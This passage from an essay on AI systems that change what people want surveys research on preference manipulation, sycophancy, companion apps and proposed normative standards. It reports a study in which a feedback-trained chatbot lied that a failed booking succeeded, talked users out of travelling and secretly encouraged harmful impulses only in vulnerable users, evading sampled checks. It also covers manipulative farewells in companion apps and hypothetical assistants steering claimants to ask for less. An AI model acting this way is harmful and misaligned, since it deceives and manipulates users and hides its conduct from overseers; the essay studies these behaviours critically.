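Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, so he scores the first exposure −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure 100. Over ten steps, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each moment will always show him conspiracy theories if there are more than two steps. Yet the original Bob wants never to see them, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and the converted Bob wants always to see them, even if he stops believing.

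Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems good. If Bob hated running but came to love it after one unpleasant month, many people would approve of the assistant getting him started. The two stories have the same structure, so we can't always find the right answer from the structure alone.

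They also prove a general version of the ten-week result. Suppose a person can be in either of two cognitive states, and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could before, and it plans far enough ahead, then maximising moment-by-moment reward will favour causing the change.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues use "alignment" broadly to mean making AI systems act according to our preferences. They compare eight objectives a designer might give a system when those preferences can change. The table applies each objective to the woman's listings.

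| Objective | Which wants judge each step | Does it favour steering her? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that step | Yes, by 7.6 to 5 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Yes | Ignores everything she objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | No, by 5 to 1.2 | Can hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
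| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | No, if they would have stayed the same | Can't help her improve on how she would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, if the system leaves their development unchanged | No | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | No, since 0.5 beats 0.2 in the first week | Misses costs that come later |
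| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Depends on how she would do without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Real-time reward judges each moment by what the person wants at that moment, much as concurrentism does. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this, because people click on what they want at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to final reward, since raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. Such training can therefore reward the chatbot for flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts.

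Judging by initial wants can cause two problems, even though it sounds safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he loses interest. The system can also cause people to lose the wants it is serving. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if this would not make him happy. A system that served this ambition would get him to become a poet, and would keep encouraging him even though he would then hate being one.

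A myopic system, which looks only one step ahead, can't plan to change someone's wants and benefit later, but it can still influence people by accident. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click but makes users trust the recommendations less afterward. A myopic system always shows clickbait, while one that looks further ahead learns to avoid it. Shortening the planning horizon would protect the woman from ten weeks of steering but expose her to clickbait.

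Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability). It allows a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as the system doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any policy if another scores higher under some of those reward functions and the same under the rest. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. In the woman's case, the objective may be too permissive. Steering scores 1.2 by her original wants, so if she would have found nothing without the assistant, steering could score higher than having no assistant by both her old and new wants. If she could have scored 3 by searching on her own, steering would fail the test.

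Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. This is so even though they assume that the designer knows all of a person's possible wants and how each action would change them, which no real designer does. They are still somewhat hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem. For example, teachers change what their pupils want, and most parents accept this.

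Their framework scores events in the world, so it also can't directly represent second-order desires, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds such desires, including one that limits how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences.

### From simulated shoppers to simulated patients

The idea that a system might make people easier to satisfy first attracted attention with recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products people see. Stuart Russell made the argument in 2019, and Carroll and colleagues studied it in simulations in 2022. Much of this early work assumed that users clicked on whatever they were shown.

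*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) compares such users with more active ones. It places opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. If a user starts at x and always clicks on recommendations located at u, her opinion ends up at

ηx + (1 − η)u

where η (eta) measures the lasting pull of her original opinion. If she starts at −1, the recommendations are at 1 and η is 0.4, she ends at 0.2, slightly in favour of something she used to oppose. If she gradually uses the platform less as she notices the drift, she can end up where she started. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they show what could happen to people who behave in these ways, without telling us how many do.

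Newer simulations replace the formula with language models that simulate the users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper picked one item from a list of recommendations, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices. They compared traditional recommenders, which score items one by one, with generative ones, which produce a sequence of codes that identifies an item. The generative systems generally kept showing shoppers a wider range of products, and larger models kept better access to niche items. But the codes the generative systems produced could become more concentrated over time.

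The range of toys can narrow without shoppers becoming easier to please. Yang and colleagues' shoppers had to choose something in every round, so they could not walk away dissatisfied. Each also kept a fixed profile based on a real customer's past purchases, which probably limited how much its tastes could change.

In an experiment closer to the woman's case, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted this. After training, it often lied that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of travelling, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with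 this weather?" Users who no longer wanted to travel would have no reason to complain about the failed booking.

In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

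Their most worrying result came from conversations modelled on therapy, in which some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their worst impulses and others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded the harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The researchers had written gullibility or dependence into those users' backgrounds, so they were probably easier to spot than real people would be. Still, a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed it too, and extra safety training helped only partly.

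### Four weeks with a friendly AI

The most detailed evidence about real people comes from two trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied how much one language model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with its users and measured the effects on them.

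A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers used pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it, to find a list called a steering vector, which makes the model more relationship-seeking when added to its internal numbers. They multiplied the vector by a strength, λ, of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 1, the model was warm and sociable, joked, expressed emotions and talked about experiences of its own, while at −1 it was cold and formal. Participants could not easily undo the steering by asking the model to behave differently, though they might have been able to if the researchers had only given the model written instructions.

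In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person's λ, the topic (personal matters or British politics), and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. The researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within each one.

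The table compares relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) with relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. All answers are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
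| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the start and the end |

Kirk and colleagues treat the first row as a measure of liking and the last two as signs of wanting, a distinction they borrow from addiction research. People enjoyed the friendly models less over time and slowly came to like the formal ones more. But those with friendly models became sadder at the end of each week and more inclined to seek AI companionship later. A single session had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later, so the new want seems to have developed through repeated use.

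People liked the models best, and became most attached to them, at a λ of about 0.5, which was below the maximum. They found the most effusive version somewhat off-putting. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, not far below the level with the largest effects.

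Twenty-three percent of participants showed the worrying pattern of coming to want the AI more while liking it less. Liking and wanting rose together for 45 percent and fell together for 18 percent, and the other 14 percent liked it more without wanting it more. The worrying pattern appeared in roughly 25 percent of people given a relationship-seeking model and 21 percent of those given a relationship-avoiding one, or about one additional person for every 23. When the model was friendly and the conversations were also personal, there was one additional person for every 11. The one-in-23 estimate relies on a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025, so the evidence for it is only moderately strong.

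Some of the sadness used to measure wanting may be what people feel at the end of any pleasant routine. It rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose something they had done every weekday for a month, and it rose for users of the cold models too. When Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, 44 percent did so, but the friendly models as a group received no more goodbyes than the formal ones.

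Talking to a relationship-seeking model for four weeks had no detectable effect on people's emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations. People felt slightly better right after talking to these models, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had one session, the politics group seemed to have improved and the personal group seemed unchanged, so talking about feelings may not have harmed people so much as failed to help them.

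A hedonist would think it bad to acquire a want that grows while bringing less and less pleasure. A desire theorist might not, since the people who wanted AI companionship could easily get it. Neither could say that training caused the change, because the researchers set the models' behaviour directly. But the researchers found that ratings from a first conversation exaggerate how much people will like a friendly model later, and developers commonly train on such ratings.

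### Flattery and what people expect of their friends

Adding the steering vector also made the model more likely to agree with users and flatter them, so some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to warmth may come from this sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical AI. After one conversation, those with the flattering AI were more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers more highly and were 13 percent more willing to come back for similar advice. The experiments had no neutral AI, so part of the difference could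 come from people's dislike of criticism.

A man who asks an AI system how to make up with his brother may no longer want to by the end of the conversation. If someone then asked him whether the conversation had helped, he would probably say yes.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI and followed people for longer. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or had none. People normally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who talked to the flattering AI than among those who talked to the neutral one. Feeling understood accounted for much of the difference, but feeling more certain did not.

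The people with the flattering AI also became less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a machine raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, the ratings may be lower partly because people are judging more strictly, and they may enjoy their friends' company as much as before.

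When 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 55 percent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose an AI's style is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

The differences in these trials are small, and nobody followed the participants after the weeks of conversation ended. If someone stops talking to a flattering AI, her old standards for her friends may return within days. Studies of people who already use AI companions heavily can't settle this because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, isolated people may be more likely to seek out such companions.

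### Rewards for wanting less and for wanting more

The booking chatbot tried to get rid of a want, while the friendly models strengthened one. Training on different scores can produce these two behaviors. A system scored on whether people are satisfied can gain by lowering their wants or redirecting them towards something easier to provide. A score for engagement, such as time spent or number of visits, can reward raising wants, especially those that bring people back.

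Suppose a woman has three conversations a week with a companion app and rates each at 0.9. Changes to the app then make her want and have ten a week, though she enjoys each one less and rates it 0.6. A developer who trained on average ratings would reverse the changes, but one who trained on visits or on the sum of her ratings would keep them, since the sum rises from 2.7 to 6 and her visits more than triple. A satisfaction score can therefore also reward increasing a user's wants, if it counts every satisfied want and ignores how many the system created.

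The same difference would arise in the woman's search for a flat. An assistant scored on her satisfaction could succeed by finding her a home or by getting her to stop minding the one she has. A property site that depends on visits gains from neither, because in both cases she stops looking. It gains most if she keeps believing that the right flat may be listed tomorrow.

Companion apps usually earn money from engagement. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of five major apps, all of which used emotionally manipulative messages when people tried to leave. These messages kept people in the conversation longer. The apps can also create a new want in users, to look after a companion that seems to need them, so leaving means abandoning someone as well as losing a comfort. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) finds that companion platforms are developing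 ways to make money from this attachment, such as limiting how much people can talk. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that one app, Flourish, had no manipulative farewells, so developers can evidently build companions without them.

Trials with people have found that AI systems can make users want more from them, but the examples of a system learning to lower or redirect a want to get a better rating come from simulations. It can also be hard to tell from outside which incentive produced a behavior. Flattery, for example, raises both ratings and the wish to return, so a developer could end up with it by training on either.

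Asking people later, when the novelty has gone, would help with the friendly models, whose advantage in engagement shrank by more than half in a month, but not with steering, because by then the person answers with the wants she has acquired. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. An assistant trained on her future satisfaction learns that calming her health worries works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt, and if asked a year later, she would truthfully say that she was satisfied.

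## When may an AI system change what a person wants?

Alice's assistant was bound to affect what she wanted. Nagging her about vegetables might have strengthened her wish to eat well or put her off it, and calming her worries weakened it. If the assistant had said nothing, the burger adverts would have influenced her unopposed. An assistant that someone uses every day has to choose what to mention first and how to put it, and the effects of these choices add up. The woman in the two-room flat, for example, will see either the larger flats or the cheaper ones first, because her assistant has to list them in some order.

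Even asking people what they want can change it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran review research showing that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities are the same. People also often come to value something more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew sadder about the end of each week's conversations even if their AI was cold and formal.

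So an assistant can't avoid all influence, and we need standards for telling good influence from bad. Five seem promising: the person consents, the influence isn't hidden, she approves of the change on reflection, she can reverse it, and the change keeps her options open.

### A shopper, a benefits office and a video app

Ruth buys clothes online most nights and owes €9,000. One morning she asks her assistant to help her stop.

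A government benefits office gives claimants an assistant that answers questions and fills in forms. It never says anything false, but it mentions the smallest awards first, praises people for managing on little, and describes appeals as slow and stressful. After a few months, claimants ask for less and complain less.

Daniel loves long films with subtitles. He finishes short clips more often than films, so his video app shows him more clips. Two years later he prefers clips and finds films tedious. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar risk, that a recommender optimising for immediate enjoyment could shorten people's attention spans by showing them ever faster and more stimulating material.

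Most people would probably welcome the help Ruth gets, condemn the benefits office and feel uneasy about Daniel's case. A good standard should explain these reactions or give us a reason to revise them.

### Consent and openness

Ruth asked the assistant in the morning to help her shop less, but at midnight she tells it to forget all that and find her some boots, so her consent doesn't settle the case by itself. The assistant has a good reason to give the morning request priority, because that request was about how to treat requests like the midnight one. Frankfurt's unwilling addict similarly doesn't want his craving to determine what he does. Ruth could make her wishes clearer by saying in advance what the assistant should do at midnight. Even then, she would have agreed only to shop less, and an assistant that got her to stop caring how she looked would go well beyond that.

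If the benefits office added a line about "managing expectations" to its terms of use, a claimant who needs the money for rent couldn't refuse, so her agreement would mean little. Daniel chose every clip himself, but he never agreed to lose his taste for films, because nobody knew that would happen and so nobody asked him.

We can test for openness by asking whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. A 48-hour delay on purchases works on Ruth even though she knows its purpose. If the office displayed a banner reading "This service is designed to make you expect less," its efforts would fail, which is a good reason to distrust them.

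Disclosure would help Daniel less. He could read a notice that the app tends to move people towards shorter videos, and click on the next clip anyway. The effect may also be unplanned, in which case there is no plan to disclose. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues make this point about AI companions in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). People can recognise a scammer and guard against him, but it is hard to notice an effect that neither the system nor the user intended.

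### Approval before and after

Reflective endorsement looks more promising because it concerns the change itself. We can ask for a person's considered opinion of the change beforehand, afterward, or both.

| Change | Would approve beforehand? | Approves afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth loses her urge to shop | Yes | Yes |
| A claimant stops hoping for a larger award | No | Often |
| Daniel comes to prefer clips to films | No | Yes |
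| A bored pupil comes to love poetry | No | Yes |

Daniel and the pupil give the same answers. We can't distinguish their cases by whether they approve afterwards, because in both cases the influence helped produce the approval. A claimant who has learned from the office's assistant to think of a full award as greed may sincerely say that she wouldn't want to be greedy.

Requiring approval beforehand would rule out what happened to Daniel, but also what the poetry teacher did. That loss may be acceptable for adults using an AI system, because they can ask to have their tastes shaped, whereas a child needs other people to shape hers before she can judge them. Daniel could tell the app to broaden his taste and surprise him, which would permit it to interest him in opera but not to wear down his patience.

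This rule can still allow a large change if it happens in small steps. Suppose Daniel would approve, both before and after each change, of watching things ten minutes shorter. Eleven such steps would take him from two-hour films to ten-minute clips, a change he would have refused at the start. To prevent this, the app would have to compare his present taste with what he wanted a year or two ago, not just last month.

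He could also take a break from the app and then decide. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. A break can weaken an influence that depends on daily exposure, so Daniel's opinion after a month away would be better evidence than his opinion between two clips, though a break might not bring back a taste that took him years to acquire.

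### Reversing a change and keeping options open

Ruth doesn't want the change to be too easy to reverse. If she can lift a block on shopping sites with one tap, it won't stop her from buying things at midnight. A block that takes two days to lift is still reversible, and it gives her time to think.

Claimants who later change their minds may still lose money. A woman who learns next year that she could have had a larger award will want it again, but if the office doesn't backdate claims, she will have lost a year of the extra money. Daniel can press a reset button that clears the app's record of him and changes what it shows him, but he will still be restless twenty minutes into a film.

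The standard has to cover whether people know about their options and can still imagine wanting them, which is much harder to measure than whether a page is online. If we count only the options that remain available, we get almost the opposite of the verdicts most people would give. The claim form is still on the office's website and the films are still in the app's catalogue, so only Ruth's assistant takes an option away.

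### The norms of a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should stop treating people's preferences as the final target. If someone's preferences change because she has learned more, an assistant can aim at what she would want if she were well informed. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate choice or a new way of life. The new preferences are then no more informed or rational than the old ones, so asking what she would want if she were well informed doesn't tell the assistant which to serve.

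Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role. For a general-purpose assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant, which they sketch as follows:

- it doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that her preferences in one situation carry over to another;
- when she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best;
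- it respects the values behind her requests, and lets those values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them;
- it respects other people too, and may try to dissuade her if she wants to hurt someone in anger.

They think developers already do some of this without describing it that way. When people rate a chatbot's answers during training, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. These are standards for the chatbot's role, and the ratings are evidence about those standards.

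This approach works well in the benefits office case. A human adviser who steered people away from money they were entitled to would be bad at her job, even if they went home content. We can say so without deciding which theory of welfare is true. The approach also helps with Ruth's case, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests.

The role of Daniel's app is less clear. Nobody has settled whether a recommender should be like a good librarian, who introduces readers to books they might grow into, or like a jukebox, which plays whatever people pick. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow an assistant to support only "normatively acceptable" kinds of change, and they admit that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards.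 That is a fair way to settle what a recommender is for, but Daniel would need to take part in the negotiation, and at present the company writes the standards.

### When the influence comes from a relationship

Kirk and colleagues focus on people who feel they have a relationship with an AI system. They define socioaffective alignment as making a system serve its user's goals while accounting for how the system and the user change each other. People take advice more readily from someone they feel close to, so an AI companion can probably change a person's wants more easily than a search engine can.

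A system engages in "social reward hacking" when it uses social cues to change what a user wants or perceives in a way that earns it better ratings or longer conversations but harms her long-term well-being. The companion apps' manipulative farewells would be an example.

Kirk and colleagues ask designers to address three conflicts within one person. She has to balance what she wants now against what is good for her later. She has to make her own choices while an adviser is shaping her preferences. She may also value an AI companion while needing other people. They connect these conflicts with the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging and connection).

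They would allow a system to offer Ruth evidence and arguments for changing her habits, if she is looking for that. Their account of competence counts against the benefits office, because it includes being able to change one's surroundings, "not merely acquiescing to existing circumstances". A claimant who has learned to accept a small award has less competence in this sense, even if she is calmer.

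The three needs work like a short objective list, so anyone who rejects such lists will want a further argument. They also don't settle Daniel's case, since a man can be competent, autonomous and well loved while watching clips. Kirk and colleagues accept that it is still hard to tell legitimate preference change from undue influence. They suggest designing systems that show users patterns they wouldn't approve of if they knew about them, which would help Daniel. If the app showed him that his average viewing had fallen from 110 minutes to 6, he could decide whether he minded.

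### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran treat the problem as one of control. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that make up her identity, and abstract values. An AI system should try to improve her well-being over time, but only in ways that meet five conditions.

Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may cause between the layers. If a man works such long hours to support his family that he never sees them, the system could help him change his hours so that his work serves his family again. But a system can also reduce conflict by removing the better side. For example, Ruth would feel less torn if she came to see herself as a proud collector whose debt was justified.

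The reflective endorsement condition limits how dissatisfied a person may be when looking back. Kanwal and Tran judge this by the person's preferences at the end of the period, when Daniel's approval is least reliable. Suppose he would have rated his regret about the change 8 out of 10 beforehand but rates it 1 out of 10 afterwards. If the condition allows regret of up to 2, the app passes.

Bounded influence makes up for some of this. It compares how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would develop under some baseline, and limits the gap between the two:

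sum of the gaps over time ≤ B, and each gap ≤ δ

Suppose Daniel's taste for films starts at 80 out of 100 and would have stayed there, but the app lowers it by 2 points a month. The gap from that baseline is 2 in the first month, 4 in the second and 24 after a year. If δ is 10, the app breaks that limit in the sixth month. If B, the limit on the sum of the monthly gaps, is 100, the app breaks it in the tenth month, when the sum reaches 110. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their definition limits the distance from the baseline at any moment. This definition is useful because it catches slow drift that a check on each monthly step would miss.

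The result depends on the baseline. If Daniel would otherwise have used a rival app that lowered his taste for films by 1.5 points a month, the gap grows by half a point a month and is 6 after a year, within the limit of 10. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies, and for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They also say that no intervention doesn't work as a baseline when a person's preferences are already on a harmful path, as in addiction. Ruth would go on shopping without help, so compared with that, the help she asked for could count as too much influence.

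Epistemic integrity requires that a system not increase, in expectation, the factual errors that affect what people want. The benefits office violates this condition even though its assistant says nothing false. If the average award is €310 a month and a claimant's estimate falls from €300 to €220, her error grows from €10 to €90. But the condition concerns only the size of an error, so the assistant could lower someone's estimate from €400 to €220 without violating it, since both figures are off by €90.

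The last condition, empowerment, applies when the system is unsure what a person really wants. The system should then preserve her ability to shape her own future, including her ability to change her beliefs and preferences. This condition best expresses what is wrong in Daniel's case, but Kanwal and Tran develop it the least, giving no formula or threshold.

They don't present the five conditions as the only correct ones, and they think the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. A daily companion with a long memory needs to meet such conditions, though an app that someone opens twice a year may not need to meet any.

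### Taking people at their word

All three proposals let a designer set aside what a person says she wants for the sake of her values, her needs or her future freedom. An older and simpler rule is to do what she asks and leave her wants alone. People usually know more about their own lives than an adviser does. It is also much easier to check whether an assistant did what someone asked than whether it served her deeper values, so under this rule a firm or an official with bad motives would find it harder to pretend to serve her.

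Mistakes are also easier to correct under this rule. If the woman in the flat gets a bigger home and regrets it, she can say so and ask for something else. If an assistant wrongly talks her out of wanting one, she has nothing to complain about, so she and the developer may never discover the error.

But people's requests can conflict, as Ruth's do, and some requests would harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people often have no complete ranking of their options, so an assistant that insists on finding one may invent it. The rule also gives little protection against gradual influence. Daniel now asks for clips, and the app developed into its current form by giving him what he chose.

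Doing what people ask therefore works best as a default. Under it, the benefits office may not lower people's expectations without being asked, and Ruth may request a change in herself. When a system has had years to influence what people ask for, the default also needs a record of what they used to want.

### What developers and the law require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, combines this default with some fixed limits. The October 2025 version describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and makes as many instructions as possible easy to override, to "avoid being paternalistic". But it also commits OpenAI never to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or to undermine human autonomy.

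The same version added a section called "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" for signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The section is a root-level rule, so even a lonely man who says he prefers ChatGPT to people can't override it. Here OpenAI gives his long-term interests priority over his stated preference. An August 2026 update clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers.

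OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also says that responses should benefit the user, not increase revenue or time on the site that does the user no good. Applied to recommendations, this principle would rule out Daniel's app, though someone would still have to decide whether his hours of clips did him any good.

The benefits office shows a gap in these rules. Under the *Model Spec*, the developer who builds a service can give instructions that outrank those of its users and that users may never see. OpenAI says it trusts that developers who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market", but a claimant can't take her claim to a rival government. The ban on manipulation still applies, but someone has to recognize that choosing which true facts to mention first can amount to manipulation.

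Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act turns part of this into law. It bans AI systems that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, whether through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban might well cover claimants who lose money they need for rent. It almost certainly doesn't cover Daniel, because a court would hardly consider losing one's patience for films a significant harm, and the ban concerns distorted decisions more than altered tastes.

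### When wanting less saves someone else money

Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to a supplement of €1,200 a year, and 60 percent of them would normally claim it, at a cost to the government of €72 million a year. If an AI assistant discourages people from claiming and the figure falls to 45 percent, the government saves €18 million a year. Each additional claimant costs €1,200 a year, but once the assistant exists, each additional conversation costs very little. The office would also receive fewer complaints and could report that its service had improved.

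A firm can be in the same position. Giving 1,000 staff a raise of €2,000 each would cost an employer €2 million a year. A workplace assistant that got them interested in mindfulness and job titles instead might cost a small fraction of that. Some of the staff could be happier as a result, but the employer would have the same financial reason to use the assistant even if they weren't.

Sen warned that people in lasting poverty learn to want little, and in this case someone with a budget to protect would be teaching them to. The political effects could extend to other people. Voters and claimants put pressure on a government by wanting things it hasn't provided. If they stop wanting those things, ministers hear no demand and so have a reason not to provide them.

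Limits on how far an AI system may influence each person don't address its effects on collective decisions. If 51 in every 100 voters support a housing programme and an assistant persuades two of those supporters to stop caring about it, the programme loses its majority even though the other 98 voters haven't changed. Kanwal and Tran note that people also influence one another, so effects on a population can't be reduced to effects on separate individuals. OpenAI wants its models to discuss politically sensitive questions without promoting any particular agenda, but a model that habitually praises people for making do can have political effects without mentioning politics.

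Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object for similar reasons to building a single powerful system that works out what everyone wants and provides it. They expect the result to be "a tyranny of creator values" and prefer many systems with different purposes, under standards that the people affected have agreed on. Having many systems protects people who can switch between them, but does less for those who depend on one office or employer.

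Outside checks matter more for these people. An auditor could give a randomly chosen group of claimants a neutral version of the assistant and compare how many eligible people claim. If 60 percent claim with the neutral version and 45 percent with the office's own, the office has to explain the difference. The burden of proof also seems to belong with whoever saves money when people want less, since those people may no longer see anything to object to.

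An office may still tell claimants the truth about what they can get. If a fund has run out, letting people hope for it would be cruel. But the fund may have run out because a minister cut it, and a claimant who hears only that there is no money may conclude that her hopes were unreasonable. So the assistant should also tell her who made the decision and how to challenge it.
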